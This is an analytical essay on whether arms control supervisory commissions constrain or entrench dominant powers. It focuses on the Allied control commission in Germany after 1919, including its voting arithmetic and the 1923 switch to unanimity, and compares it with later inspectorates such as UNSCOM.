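# Supervisory commissions in arms control treaties: do they constrain the dominant power or entrench it?

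## What a supervisory commission is, and how to tell constraint from entrenchment

A supervisory commission is a body that checks, and sometimes directs, how a state carries out limits on its weapons and armed forces. A treaty or a United Nations Security Council resolution gives it authority, usually over a state that has just lost a war. The best-known commission began work in Germany in 1919. Its officers, who came from France, Britain, Italy, Belgium and Japan, counted the weapons that the Treaty of Versailles no longer allowed Germany to keep and supervised their destruction. The Security Council created a commission for Iraq in 1991, after the Gulf War. Governments have also founded permanent inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons, and there are now proposals for one to monitor the computing centres where companies train artificial intelligence (AI).

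Strong states create these commissions, which makes their purpose hard to determine. A commission can constrain a strong state by requiring it to persuade its partners and follow rules before it punishes a rival. It can also entrench the strong state's advantage by keeping the rival weak for longer and at less cost than an army of occupation would. The same commission can have both effects, even in the same year.

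### Why victors limit arms

Most wars end without any arrangement of this kind. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a collection of case studies from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives three reasons. The winning army has often already destroyed or captured the loser's weapons. Sometimes the winner has neither the power nor the wish to impose limits, as with Britain after the Falklands War of 1982. And when the victor occupies all of the loser's territory, as in Germany in 1945, the loser has no army left to limit.

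On Tanner's account, victors find control attractive mainly when a war stops before they have broken the loser's forces. In November 1918 the German army marched home in good order, its General Staff still functioned, and the factories of the Ruhr were undamaged. The Allies would have suffered heavy losses occupying the country, and they wanted a quick end to the war because revolution in Germany threatened to spread to its neighbours. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 faced a comparable choice. The Security Council had not authorised it to occupy Iraq, other Arab states would have been uneasy about an occupation, and the White House worried that the country might break apart. In both cases, the victors imposed disarmament under inspection instead of fighting on.

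Victors also use controls to let a defeated state rearm at a pace they accept. The Korean War convinced Western governments in 1950 that they needed German soldiers against the Soviet Union. They placed West Germany's new arms under the supervision of the Western European Union, an alliance that West Germany itself joined, and the supervision lasted until 1986. Tanner thinks such controls matter more politically than militarily. Finally, victors use controls to keep former partners apart. After the Second World War, they forbade Germany's former allies to cooperate with Germany or Japan on armaments.

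In August 1946, a group of American officers considered the same choice from the victor's side in *Demilitarization of Defeated Nations*, a course paper for the US Army's Command and Staff College (Rogers, Jones and colleagues, 1946). They rejected destroying the loser outright because any country able to fight the United States would matter so much to world trade and politics that removing it would leave a vacuum, which another, perhaps more dangerous, power would fill. Leaving the loser alone, they thought, had repeatedly led to another war. So they recommended controlling the loser's capacity to make war, provided this did not strengthen anyone else who might threaten the United States. The paper is not government policy, but it is useful because it frankly acknowledges that disarming an enemy also affects the victor's standing against everyone else, including allies.

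### Imposed and negotiated limits

The term "arms control" came into use in the early 1950s. The encyclopedia American Foreign Relations defines it as cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, or less violent if it happens. The encyclopedia puts the settlements imposed in 1919 and 1945 in a separate category, "retributive measures", which also includes exterminating an enemy. It contrasts these with reciprocal measures that two or more states negotiate.

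The Allies' treatment of Germany's objections in 1919 shows the difference. They kept Germany out of the peace conference and let a German delegation comment on the finished draft. The delegation said it could accept disarmament if Germany joined the League of Nations, if the other members cut their own forces and abolished conscription within two years, and if no foreign body supervised the process. The Allies refused to discuss these conditions. Yet Germany had some reason to expect mutual limits. It had asked for peace on the basis of Wilson's Fourteen Points, and *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi 1968), a four-volume study of the arms agreements of 1919–1939, interprets the point on armaments as an obligation on both sides.

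Negotiated limits usually need some balance between the parties. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The evolution of arms control*, an essay by the security scholar Alyson Bailes, attributes the success of the Cold War treaties to the two blocs' roughly equal forces and fears. Many later measures, such as embargoes and intercepting suspect cargoes, restrain only their targets. The states enforcing them have kept their own forces, and some have enlarged them for the task.

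In the closing volume of their study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Burns and Urquidi found that the imposed treaties had the most elaborate inspection and also the most violations. The naval treaties of the period, which the sea powers negotiated among themselves, created no inspectorate and had few violations. They concluded that compliance depended on how a treaty came about and very little on how closely anyone checked it. Part of this pattern may arise because inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. However, American officers long suspected Japan of secretly fortifying its Pacific islands against its treaty promise, and Burns and Urquidi found nothing in the Japanese records to support the charge.

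Serge Sur, a lawyer who was then deputy director of the UN institute, argues in the conclusion to Tanner's volume that the contrast between imposed and negotiated limits is overdrawn. He says the limits of 1919 and 1991 were precautions against future danger and only secondarily punishments. The victors wanted to cut their own armies and needed some assurance first. He also notes that the Allies banned chemical weapons for Germany and that, a few years later, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 committed states in general not to use them. This example is weaker than it looks, because the Protocol dealt with use, while the Versailles terms also forbade Germany to make or import such weapons. But Sur does identify the difference that remains despite his objections, which is whether each state judges for itself how many weapons its security requires or has other states make that judgment for it.

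The Treaty of Lausanne of 1923 created a commission to monitor the demilitarised straits between the Aegean and the Black Sea. Turkey, whose waters these were, sat on it beside Britain, France and Italy. Burns and Urquidi call this a mixed system because Turkey would never have volunteered for such a commission but did get to modify its design.

### A commission of victors and an international body

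Who appoints the inspectors is a separate question from who wrote the limits. Article 203 of the Versailles treaty, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, put German disarmament under commissions "specially appointed for this purpose by the Principal Allied and Associated Powers". These were plainly commissions of victors, since their members were officers of the winning armies and answered to the winning governments.

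The Iraq commission looked quite different. Its chairman, Rolf Ekéus, was a diplomat from Sweden, which had not fought in the war. He reported to the Security Council, and the commission's members sat as individual experts. Johan Molander, who worked for the commission and wrote the Iraq chapter in Tanner's volume, takes this as a sign that the Council was imposing its terms impartially. But by his own account, most of the staff, including the chairman, were on loan from their governments, and the commission at first depended on what governments chose to tell it about Iraqi weapons. An international body with permanent, salaried inspectors is more independent of any single state. Even so, a strong state can greatly influence an inspectorate in which it holds no special vote if it provides the experts and the satellite pictures.

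### Dominance, constraint and entrenchment

The *limited state* is the one whose arms or activities an agreement restricts. The *dominant party* is the state, or small group of states, with the most power over the commission and over the states it inspects. A commission *constrains* the dominant party when it stops that party from doing something it wants to do and otherwise could. It *entrenches* the dominant party when it makes that party's lead larger, longer-lasting or easier to keep than it would be without a commission. Tanner reads the West German case partly as an example of how restrictions on a defeated state can preserve the victors' technological edge.

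These definitions concern a commission's effects, which may differ from what its founders intended. A government may set up a commission to keep a rival weak, then find that its allies use the commission to obstruct it. That happens because dominance has two levels. The victors of 1918 all had power over Germany, but they were not equally powerful within the alliance. After the United States declined to take part, French officers filled the places meant for Americans, and majority voting gave France the controlling influence in the commission. In 1923 the Allies changed the rule to unanimity, which let Britain block what France wanted, and inspections slowed considerably. The new rule constrained France but also eased the pressure on Germany, so the claim that a commission constrains is unclear unless it names the state being constrained.

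Rogers and colleagues recognized this second level. They wanted the United States to settle terms with its allies before the fighting stopped, while the allies still needed American help. They also wanted the victors to carry out joint inspections to make sure each kept to the agreement.

### Five questions

Five questions bring out who gains from a commission:

1. Whom do the limits bind?
2. Who decides what the commission does?
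3. Who supplies the information?
4. Who can punish a violation, or decline to?
5. Who can end supervision, or prolong it?

The written rules rarely settle them completely. On information, for instance, the limited state normally starts by submitting a *baseline declaration*, its own account of what it holds, which inspectors then check on the ground. But inspectors need to know where to look, and much of that knowledge may come from the few states with good *national technical means*, the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a state uses to watch others.

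Punishment, too, is usually outside the commission's power. The inspectors of the 1920s could establish that Germany had broken a rule, but they could only complain, first to the German government and then to a conference of Allied ambassadors. The ambassadors could at most advise their governments to occupy more territory. Britain in particular often thought this penalty too heavy for the offence, so the Allies increasingly left it unused. A state that can block punishment has power over the outcome, even when it appears to be doing nothing.

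The American officers of 1946 proposed to keep controls in force "until such program is no longer to our national interest", which would let the dominant party alone decide when they end. A partner, a fixed term or a voting rule can take that freedom away, though voting rules sometimes preserve it. A Security Council resolution with no expiry date stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any of the five permanent members can block that vote. This *reverse veto* lets a single state keep supervision going after most others want it to end.

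### Compared with what?

None of these answers alone shows whether a commission constrains the strong state or entrenches it. Each must be compared with what that state would have done without a commission, which is hard to establish because nobody observed it. The state might have kept an army in the defeated country, monitored it from outside and threatened to bomb it, or withdrawn.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty shows how much the comparison matters. It limited the American fleet to the same size as the British and held Japan to a smaller one. But American voters and politicians did not much want to build warships, and for years the United States did not even build up to its allowance. The limit therefore did little to constrain the United States. It mostly held back Japan, which Burns and Urquidi suggest might otherwise have pulled much further ahead of what the Americans actually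 built.

In the German case, the answer differs among the victors. Marshal Foch, the French commander, wanted large Allied forces to stay in place to contain Germany. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, could not supply his share without peacetime conscription, which British voters would have hated, so he proposed disarming Germany instead. Disarmament was a way for Britain to keep what it had won without conscription, and insofar as inspectors made it effective, they entrenched the British position. Lloyd George also hoped that a disarmed Germany would leave France without an excuse for its large army. That would have constrained France, but there is little sign that it did. Tanner finds that the French never regarded German disarmament as a substitute for large standing forces of their own.

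There is one more trap in the comparison. The limits and the commission are different things, and limits can exist without anyone to inspect them. Japan after 1945 had no arms control commission under its peace treaty and restricted its forces through its own constitution. To credit or blame a commission, one has to show what inspection, voting or delay added to the limits themselves. The main cases allow that test to different degrees:

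- 1919–1927: the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission in Germany (the Control Commission).
- 1947: the peace treaty with Italy, which became a model for the treaties with Germany's smaller allies.
- 1954–1986: the Western European Union's control of West German arms.
- From 1991: the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in Iraq.
- Since 1957: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material.
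- Since 1997: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.
- Still a proposal: an inspectorate for AI computing power.

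## What the defeated states were allowed to keep

The Treaty of Versailles left Germany an army of 100,000 men, no more than 4,000 of them officers. Articles 159 to 163, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, allowed at most seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. The army could only keep order at home and control the frontiers. Germany also had to dissolve the General Staff, the corps of officers who had planned its campaigns. According to Tanner, the cap on divisions was meant to stop Germany from spreading its 100,000 men thinly over many units as a *cadre*, a trained core that recruits would fill out in wartime.

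The drafters also tried to stop Germany from keeping soldiers under other job titles. Germany could employ no more customs officers and forest guards than in 1913, its police could grow only with the population, and none of them could assemble for military training. The Allies later relaxed the rule on police, settling in 1926 on a limit of 140,000, which allowed Germany more policemen than soldiers.

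Germany could not have tanks, armoured cars, poison gas, submarines or military aircraft. Its navy could keep six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. Marshal Foch had also wanted a limit on military spending, but the Allies left it out, and Germany spent money on research and new designs. It later built fast, powerful battleships under a clause that limited their tonnage but not the size of their guns.

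The main limits in the post-war settlements were these:

| State and year | Ground forces | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919 | 100,000 | No tanks, submarines, air force or General Staff |
| Austria, 1919 | 30,000 | No conscription or air force |
| Bulgaria, 1919 | 20,000 | No conscription or air force |
| Hungary, 1920 | 35,000 | No conscription or air force |
| Italy, 1947 | 185,000, plus 65,000 Carabinieri (military police) | 200 tanks; no bombers |
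| Finland, 1947 | 34,400 | 60 aircraft; no bombers |
| Hungary, 1947 | 65,000 | 90 aircraft; no bombers |
| Romania, 1947 | 120,000, plus 5,000 for anti-aircraft artillery | 150 aircraft; no bombers |
| Bulgaria, 1947 | 55,000, plus 1,800 for anti-aircraft artillery | 90 aircraft; no bombers |
| Iraq, 1991 | No ceiling | No nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; no ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km |

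The treaties with Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria followed the German model, but army ceilings were not set in proportion to population. Germany had about ten times Austria's population but was allowed an army little more than three times as large, which suggests that the victors set the numbers by how much they feared each state. The treaties of 1947 allowed air forces and concentrated on restricting weapons suited to attack, such as bombers, submarines and guided missiles. The 1954 controls on West Germany and Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms for Iraq, went further in this direction by singling out types of weapon. Iraq kept its remaining tanks and infantry, but an embargo prevented it from buying replacement equipment abroad.

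### How the German ceiling fell to 100,000

Tanner says the Allies began with a figure of 400,000 men for Germany. Burns and Urquidi, whose study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency draws on the conference minutes, put the starting figure at 330,000. They calculate it from the number of rifles that a committee under the French minister Louis Loucheur proposed in February 1919 to let Germany keep. The committee's terms would have lasted only as long as the armistice. On 12 February the victors decided to put permanent limits in the peace treaty instead, and a military committee under Foch cut the figure to 200,000 conscripts serving for one year, plus 9,000 officers.

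Lloyd George objected at once that 200,000 recruits a year would give Germany two million trained men in ten years and four million in twenty. Foch answered that such men would be only "soldiers of a sort". He said the quality of an army lay in its cadres, and a small standing army would supply those ready-made. Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, observed that Germany already had two or three million trained soldiers, so the important thing was to take away their weapons, but nobody took up his point.

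Burns and Urquidi think Lloyd George and Foch were both defending domestic policies in military language. Lloyd George had promised British voters an end to conscription. Foch wanted to preserve it in France, and a ban in Germany would set an awkward precedent. Burns and Urquidi ask why France did not adopt long service if it really produced the stronger army. Foch had a point about cadres, however. During the 1920s General Hans von Seeckt trained Germany's small army as a corps of future leaders. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the result, because even with every illegally trained man mobilised, Germany could not have matched France's active troops, and it had no heavy weapons.

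Lloyd George had won over Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, before the Council took up his plan for a volunteer army. When Lloyd George announced that he would never accept short-service conscription, Clemenceau agreed, and that settled the argument. German soldiers would be volunteers serving for at least twelve years.

France then asked for a smaller German army. Conscripts spend much of their short service in training, so the planners reckoned that 140,000 long-service men were worth 200,000 conscripts. This was a rough estimate. Clemenceau said that half of a short-service army was ineffective, which taken literally gives 100,000, while the American general Tasker Bliss favoured a cut of a quarter, which gives 150,000. Foch insisted on 100,000. Bliss doubted that Germany could safely keep order with fewer than 140,000, but Lloyd George said that France had the right to a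 decisive voice because the matter affected it most. The Council accepted 100,000 without further debate.

Clemenceau said openly that a larger German army would require a larger army to face it, and that once the other Allies had demobilised, France would probably have to provide that army alone. Foch argued, less convincingly, that the United States managed with 100,000 soldiers for 100 million people. Lansing replied that it also had 125,000 National Guardsmen and large police forces, perhaps 350,000 trained men in all.

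President Wilson had been away during most of this bargaining. When he returned in March, he tried to restore conscription to the terms. Lloyd George threatened to withdraw support for the League of Nations, and Wilson dropped the matter.

Britain thus got the volunteer army it wanted for Germany and could send its own conscripts home. It compromised on the size of that army partly because the German army worried it less than the German fleet, which the armistice had already removed. Before the war Britain had tried to keep a "two-power standard", a navy as strong as the next two combined. In March 1920, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the First Lord of the Admiralty announced a one-power standard. The limits on Germany therefore made Britain's position at sea cheaper to maintain, as did friendship with the United States, which had the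 only comparable navy. France faced a much smaller German army across its border and kept its own conscripts.

The terms did not settle how Germany would defend itself. Balfour, the British foreign secretary, warned that such an army would leave Germany at the mercy of even its small neighbours unless someone guaranteed its safety. Clemenceau answered that the League would guarantee it. But Germany would not be a member at first, and French representatives were themselves complaining that the League's guarantees were inadequate.

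### The promise of general disarmament

Wilson responded by adding a promise to the opening of Part V, the treaty's disarmament chapter. The idea seems to have come from Maurice Hankey, the British cabinet secretary, who feared that humiliation would push Germany towards the Bolsheviks. Harvard Law School's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) reproduces the text, in which Germany agrees to observe the chapter's limits in order "to render possible the initiation of a general limitation" of all nations' armaments. The sentence commits only Germany and sets no date or ceiling for anyone else.

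Article 8 of the League Covenant also covered the other members' armaments, but in softer terms than Wilson had first proposed. His Fourteen Points had called for cutting armaments to the lowest level consistent with "domestic safety". The Covenant changed this to "national safety", which left room for armies that could fight foreign wars. The victors applied this looser standard to themselves but held Germany to something close to Wilson's original one, limiting its army to internal order and frontier control.

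American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* points out that even a vague commitment by the victors to limit their own arms would help justify the restrictions on Germany and its allies. Some of the victors also believed in the commitment. In his negotiating memorandum of March 1919, Lloyd George argued that there would be no lasting peace unless the smaller European states limited their forces as well, and he wanted the leading powers to reach an understanding about their own armaments first. Yet that same month he gave assurances that Britain would keep a veto over any League disarmament plan.

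When the German delegation asked for other states to abolish conscription within two years, the Allies called their terms the "first steps" towards a general reduction. But they refused to disarm at the same time as Germany, arguing that Germany had caused the "colossal growth" of armaments and so should disarm first. According to the U.S. State Department, they added that the League might agree to change Germany's limits after admitting Germany as a member.

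Tanner writes that for the next decade France blocked serious negotiation in the League by insisting that security come before disarmament. The League's disarmament conference did not open until February 1932. Germany demanded equal rights there and walked out when it did not get them. According to Weimarer Republik's chronology *December 1932*, the United States, Britain, France and Italy granted Germany equal status in armaments on 11 December 1932.

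The concession was one of principle. According to a contemporary report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, any future convention would include Germany's equal rights, but the conference would still have to decide how to apply them. That could mean German rearmament, cuts by the others, or some of each. A dispatch in the same archive describes the German delegates as sceptical and ready to leave again if the methods proved unsatisfactory. In January 1933 the chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher, announced that Germany would return. But the Manawatu Standard's *Security for All* (1933) reported his insistence that Germany would never sign anything that gave victors and vanquished different rights.

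Three days later Adolf Hitler replaced him. France then proposed a trial period to test German good faith before any disarmament began. Germany refused, and on 14 October 1933 it left both the conference and the League, as a diplomatic history on ibiblio recounts. The American consul general in Berlin predicted that Germany would keep claiming to want peace while it rearmed.

On 9 March 1935, according to ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*, Germany informed foreign air attachés that it had an air force. A week later it restored conscription for an army of 36 divisions, more than three times the permitted number. The League Council condemned the breach in April, with only Denmark abstaining, and Germany replied that the Council had no right to judge it. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of its own. Tanner considers that this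 effectively ended the naval clauses. Britain had gained more from those clauses than any other country, and it gave them up in a bilateral deal for a new ratio that still favoured it.

### Did the limits fail because the victors stayed armed?

Tanner puts less weight on the one-sided limits the victors imposed than on the League members' failure to follow them with general disarmament. He argues that German leaders believed the arrangement left them permanently exposed to armed pressure from the Allies and that illegal rearmament was the only answer. Ordinary Germans resented it as a lasting humiliation.

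The dates are a problem for this explanation. By Tanner's own account, Seeckt was planning secret rearmament by 1920, long before anyone could know that the disarmament conference would fail. The victors also reduced their forces. France's standing army shrank from 712,000 men in 1921 to 422,000 in 1929, about half its size in 1914. That was still four times the German ceiling, and France could reverse the cuts at any time. The victors refused, at least on land, to accept a limit that other states could hold them to.

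The promise of equality in 1932 did not keep Germany in the negotiations either. It came late, and the French trial period would have delayed its effects. An earlier and firmer offer might have helped the moderate governments of the 1920s, but equality is much less likely to have satisfied Hitler.

In 1933 General Wilhelm Groener, a former German defence minister, blamed the limits themselves, claiming that the end of conscription had driven young men into paramilitary organisations, including the Nazis. Groener was not a neutral witness, and Germany's post-war turmoil would have produced armed groups anyway. But if he was even partly right, the ban on conscription that Lloyd George had fought for caused some of the damage, and disarmament by the victors would not have repaired it.

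Later victors were more sparing with such promises. The 1947 treaties had no counterpart to the Versailles preamble. Resolution 687 did describe Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a worldwide ban on chemical weapons and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. States agreed the chemical ban two years later, but the regional zone never came about. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also pairs limits on most states with a promise of disarmament by the nuclear powers.)

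Whether limits last may depend less on what the victors do with their own weapons than on whether the limited state feels safe. If so, unequal limits can last. Japan's restraint after 1945 is consistent with this. Tanner takes it as evidence that a state's own restrictions can replace those of the victors, provided they are in its constitution. Germany's leaders, by contrast, felt exposed, and even Balfour thought their army too weak for defence. Tanner's evidence about German fears supports this explanation at least as well as his own, because disarmament by the victors would have been only one way to make Germany feel safe.

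The 1947 treaties fit this explanation less neatly. Finland found its limits too tight and reinterpreted them to acquire aircraft and missiles that the treaty prohibited, but it did not free itself from the last restrictions until 1990. They lasted for over forty years beside a very well-armed Soviet Union, which suggests that a limit can survive because the weaker state dares not reject it openly. The Soviet Union had the power to enforce the ceilings in Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria but did not want to. Mihály Fülöp, in his chapter on these countries in Tanner's volume, attributes their blatant violations to Moscow's preparations for war against Yugoslavia.

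## Seats and votes on the control commission in Germany

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to disarm itself under the supervision of Allied officers. Articles 203 to 210, which created the officers' commissions, contain no rule about seats or votes. The Allied governments settled those among themselves, and until 1923 the arrangement favoured France.

### The chain of authority

Three commissions were based in Berlin. The French general Charles Nollet headed the largest, the Control Commission, which dealt with the army. British officers headed the other two, Admiral Charlton the naval commission and General Masterman of the Royal Air Force the aeronautical one. Each of the two leading victors supervised the German force it had feared most. The aeronautical commission closed in 1922 and the naval one in 1924, but the Control Commission stayed until January 1927.

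Nollet's commission had three subcommissions. French officers chaired those for manpower and fortifications, and the British general Francis Bingham chaired the one for armaments. When Nollet became France's minister of war in June 1924, another French general, Camille Walch, replaced him. Walch kept the post until the commission closed, according to the entry *Military Inter-Allied Commission of Control* in Dodis, a database of Swiss diplomatic documents.

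In Tanner's account, the Control Commission answered to the Allied Military Committee of Versailles, chaired by Marshal Foch. Foch's committee answered to the Conference of Ambassadors, a standing meeting of Allied ambassadors in Paris chaired by the French diplomat Jules Cambon. Above them was the Supreme Council, where the heads of the Allied governments made the major decisions. Frenchmen chaired all of these bodies except the Supreme Council.

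Burns and Urquidi, in their study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describe the chain a little differently. They treat Foch's committee as an adviser to the ambassadors that competed with the inspectors in Berlin for influence. The committee increasingly adopted Foch's views, which consistently matched the French government's, and it often disagreed with some of the inspectors.

The Control Commission was formally near the bottom of this hierarchy, but Tanner finds that it gained a good deal of autonomy in practice. This autonomy mattered because the treaty was vague. For example, it did not define "war material", and the ambassadors left the commissions to work out what the term covered. General Morgan, a British officer on the manpower subcommission, wondered whether a field kitchen or a motor lorry counted. The treaty also put the commissions in charge of only those clauses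 that had a deadline. Burns and Urquidi report 23 such deadlines in the military terms, covering about half the conditions. It was unclear who should supervise the rest, which included the permanent bans on tanks and on importing weapons.

The German government tried to bypass the Control Commission by taking its complaints straight to the ambassadors. The Allies stopped this in 1922.

### Staff and costs

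Nollet put his staff at 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. Morgan thought the commissions far too small for their work, and Burns and Urquidi agree, although they warn that precise figures are lacking. In *Likwidacja Sojuszniczej Komisji Kontroli w Niemczech w 1927 roku*, a study of the commission's end, the Polish historian Stanisław Sierpowski counts 21 district commissions below the Berlin headquarters. In these districts, French and Belgian officers formed one camp, the British and Italians formed another that was about as numerous but less united, and the dozen or so Japanese kept to themselves.

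These officers reported to their own governments as well as to the commission in Berlin. Sierpowski adds that some were industrial spies. In August 1922 Pierre Chardigny, a French colonel on the commission, complained to a French member of the League of Nations secretariat that his British colleagues neglected their inspections and wholly favoured the Germans. Chardigny was partisan, but Sierpowski also finds that officers from some countries, chiefly Britain, deliberately overlooked breaches. An inspector could thus weaken a decision in the field after his side had lost the vote in Berlin.

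Britain had not always wanted less inspection. When Italy raised the question of cutting the commission's staff in late 1920, the Foreign Office consulted the army. The War Office replied in *Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control in Germany* (1920) that an appreciable cut was unlikely soon, because the German army would not be down to 100,000 men until January 1921 and a large amount of surrendered material still had to be destroyed.

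Article 207 made Germany pay for the commissions. Tanner puts the cost at over 38 million gold marks by 1924, roughly 9 million dollars at the pre-war exchange rate. The U.S. State Department's notes to the treaty give lower figures of 21.8 million marks for the Control Commission and about 28.8 million for all three commissions over their whole existence. Those notes count only upkeep charged through the reparation accounts. Tanner's total may also include the labour and materials used to destroy German weapons, which Germany had to pay for too, but he does not break it down. On either figure, inspection cost the victors very little compared with keeping troops in the country.

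### Four votes out of nine

The American posts on the commission went to French officers after the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. According to Tanner, this left France with four of the nine votes on the commission's governing council. Britain had two, and Italy, Japan and Belgium had one each. The council decided by majority, so a proposal needed five votes.

France had four of the nine votes, one short of a majority, but more than four ninths of the power. One way to measure a member's power is to count the coalitions in which its vote is decisive, meaning that the coalition has at least five votes with that member and fewer than five without it. Political scientists call each member's share of all the decisive votes the Banzhaf index.

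The four other members can combine in 16 ways, including the case in which none of them votes in favour. France's votes are decisive in 14 of the 16. The exceptions are when nobody joins France, which leaves it with only four votes, and when all the others vote together, which gives them five without it. Britain, Italy, Japan and Belgium are each decisive in just two cases: when that member alone joins France, and when all four vote together against France. France therefore has 14 of the 22 decisive cases.

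| Member | Votes | Decisive cases | Share of power by majority | Share if France had 3 votes of 8 | Share under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 14 | 64% | 44% | 20% |
| Britain | 2 | 2 | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Italy, Japan, Belgium (each) | 1 | 2 | 9% | 12% | 20% |

The other members could outvote France only with both of Britain's votes and Belgium's single vote, so Britain's second vote gave it no advantage over Belgium.

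Tanner does not say how many of France's votes came from the American vacancy. If it was two, France, Britain and the United States would originally have had two votes and 23 per cent of the power each, and each of the smaller members would have had 10 per cent. Taking over the American votes would then have almost tripled France's share and reduced Britain's from 23 to 9 per cent, although Britain would still have had two votes.

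The number of French votes is uncertain. Tanner gives four out of nine in a footnote, but his chart of the commission shows three French members out of eight. The chart lists Nollet separately as chairman, however, and Sierpowski also counts nine officers at headquarters, drawn from the same five countries, though he does not say how many came from each. Most likely, Nollet was the ninth member and had the fourth French vote. Even if he voted only to break ties, the distribution of power would be the same, because France would still need only one other country's support to win a vote.

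If Nollet had no vote at all, France would be decisive in 11 cases out of 25, Britain in five and each of the others in three. France would still be the strongest member, but Britain's second vote would give it more power than the members with one vote.

The index counts all coalitions as equally likely, but Belgium, which Germany had invaded, usually sided with France. If the two always voted together, they had five votes out of nine and could carry every proposal, even if Britain, Italy and Japan all opposed it. With three French votes out of eight, they would have had only four and would have needed another partner for a majority. The figure of 64 per cent therefore probably understates French power in most disputes under the nine-vote arrangement.

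### The change to unanimity

French dominance of the Control Commission annoyed the other Allies, especially the British. British officials had also seen a majority outvote their delegate on the Reparation Commission, a separate body that dealt with Germany's payments. In December 1922 it declared Germany in default over timber deliveries. The British delegate voted against, as the American ambassador in Paris reported in the telegram *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State*. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, the following month.

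During 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors replaced majority voting on the Control Commission with unanimity, which gave each of the five members a veto. The only winning coalition was now all five together, so each member was decisive in exactly one case and had 20 per cent of the voting power.

The shares were equal, but the commission had become much less able to act. The five members can divide into supporters and opponents of a proposal in 32 ways. Under the old rule, 16 of these divisions passed the proposal, and under the new rule only one did. A veto is most useful to a member that is content with inaction. Britain increasingly was, whereas France wanted inspections to continue and now needed British consent. In effect, the new rule shifted the advantage from France to Britain, even though it treated all five members alike.

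Tanner blames the new rule for the slowdown in inspections that followed, but the timing makes this hard to establish. By his own account, German resistance to the occupation of the Ruhr suspended inspections for almost two years from early 1923, and it would have done so under any voting rule. Sierpowski adds that Nollet gradually did less. He faced German obstruction, lenient British officers and indifferent Italian ones, and the ambassadors were urging some accommodation with Germany. The Allies still agreed under the unanimity rule to a five-month general inspection once the Ruhr crisis was over. The veto probably stopped France from directing the commission against British wishes, but it may account for only a small part of the slowdown.

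*The Treaty of Versailles, German Disarmament and the International Order* (2023) traces many of the commission's troubles to differences between Britain and France about what disarmament was for. These differences lay behind the quarrel over votes. A voting rule could determine which view prevailed at a given time, but it could not resolve the disagreement.

Tanner does not explain why the French, who chaired the ambassadors' meetings, accepted a change so damaging to them. One possible reason is that the British could walk out.

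### Pressure outside the vote

The British government made that threat in November 1923. Heideking (1979), in *Das Ende der Sanktionspolitik*, reconstructs the dispute from the ambassadors' files. German officers were still refusing all contact with French and Belgian inspectors, and on 10 November the German government asked the Allies to postpone the resumption of inspections. The Kaiser's eldest son returned to Germany from exile in the Netherlands the same day. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, used both events to argue that the Allies should demand immediate full inspections and the prince's extradition or banishment, and threaten to occupy more German territory. If the Allies refused, he was prepared to act alone.

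The ambassadors discussed this on 15 November. Belgium had no permanent seat because it was not one of the principal powers, but its ambassador could take part in matters that concerned it. He supported France without reservation. The Italian ambassador looked for a compromise, the Japanese ambassador wanted no military measures, and the British ambassador, Lord Crewe, rejected any threat of sanctions. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, then told Crewe to warn the others that if France went ahead alone, Britain might have to leave the Conference of Ambassadors and possibly the control commissions.

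By the next meeting, on 19 November, France had lost its supporters. Benito Mussolini had instructed the Italian ambassador to back Crewe. Heideking gives two reasons: Mussolini feared that France would become too powerful, and he hoped to help Britain's Conservative government in an approaching election. The Belgian government did not want to depend on France alone, and its ambassador now said the Allies should threaten sanctions only if they all agreed. Cambon and his deputy gave way. The ambassadors drafted notes that committed the Allies only to consult again if Germany kept resisting. They also agreed to tell the inspectors to use their rights very cautiously and to consult the Allied ambassadors in Berlin before acting.

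A calculation of voting power captures little of this. Britain's strongest leverage was its ability to leave, which would have turned an Allied inspection into a French and Belgian one. Poincaré's own military advisers thought British support highly desirable for any new occupation. Belgium and Italy had reasons for changing sides that had little to do with German armaments. But the dispute does support one result of the calculation, which is that under majority voting on the Control Commission, only the other four members together could defeat France. By 19 November, something close to that combination had formed among the ambassadors.

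### States without a vote

Germany had no vote at any level of the chain, under either rule. The change of 1923 moved influence from one victor to another, but the victors as a group kept all their authority over Germany. The German government benefited because Britain happened to want lighter inspection. According to Sierpowski, British diplomats argued in the League and among the ambassadors for inspections that would be largely a formality. Germany could not instruct the British, however, and could lose their support whenever Britain and France agreed.

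Some of the states with most to fear from German rearmament had no vote either. Poland bordered Germany but had no seat on the Control Commission. Its envoy in Berlin considered it extremely important that the commission stay. In 1924 Britain proposed that the League take over the inspection of Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, and several of their neighbours asked to sit on the League Council whenever it discussed the subject. Everyone understood that the answer would set a precedent for Germany. Poland suggested admitting any state that bordered the inspected country, felt threatened by it and had signed the peace treaty with it. Sierpowski notes that, in Germany's case, Poland was the only state that met all three tests and did not already have a Council seat. A committee of lawyers chosen by the Council's members advised against admitting more states, with the Belgian and Czechoslovak lawyers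 dissenting.

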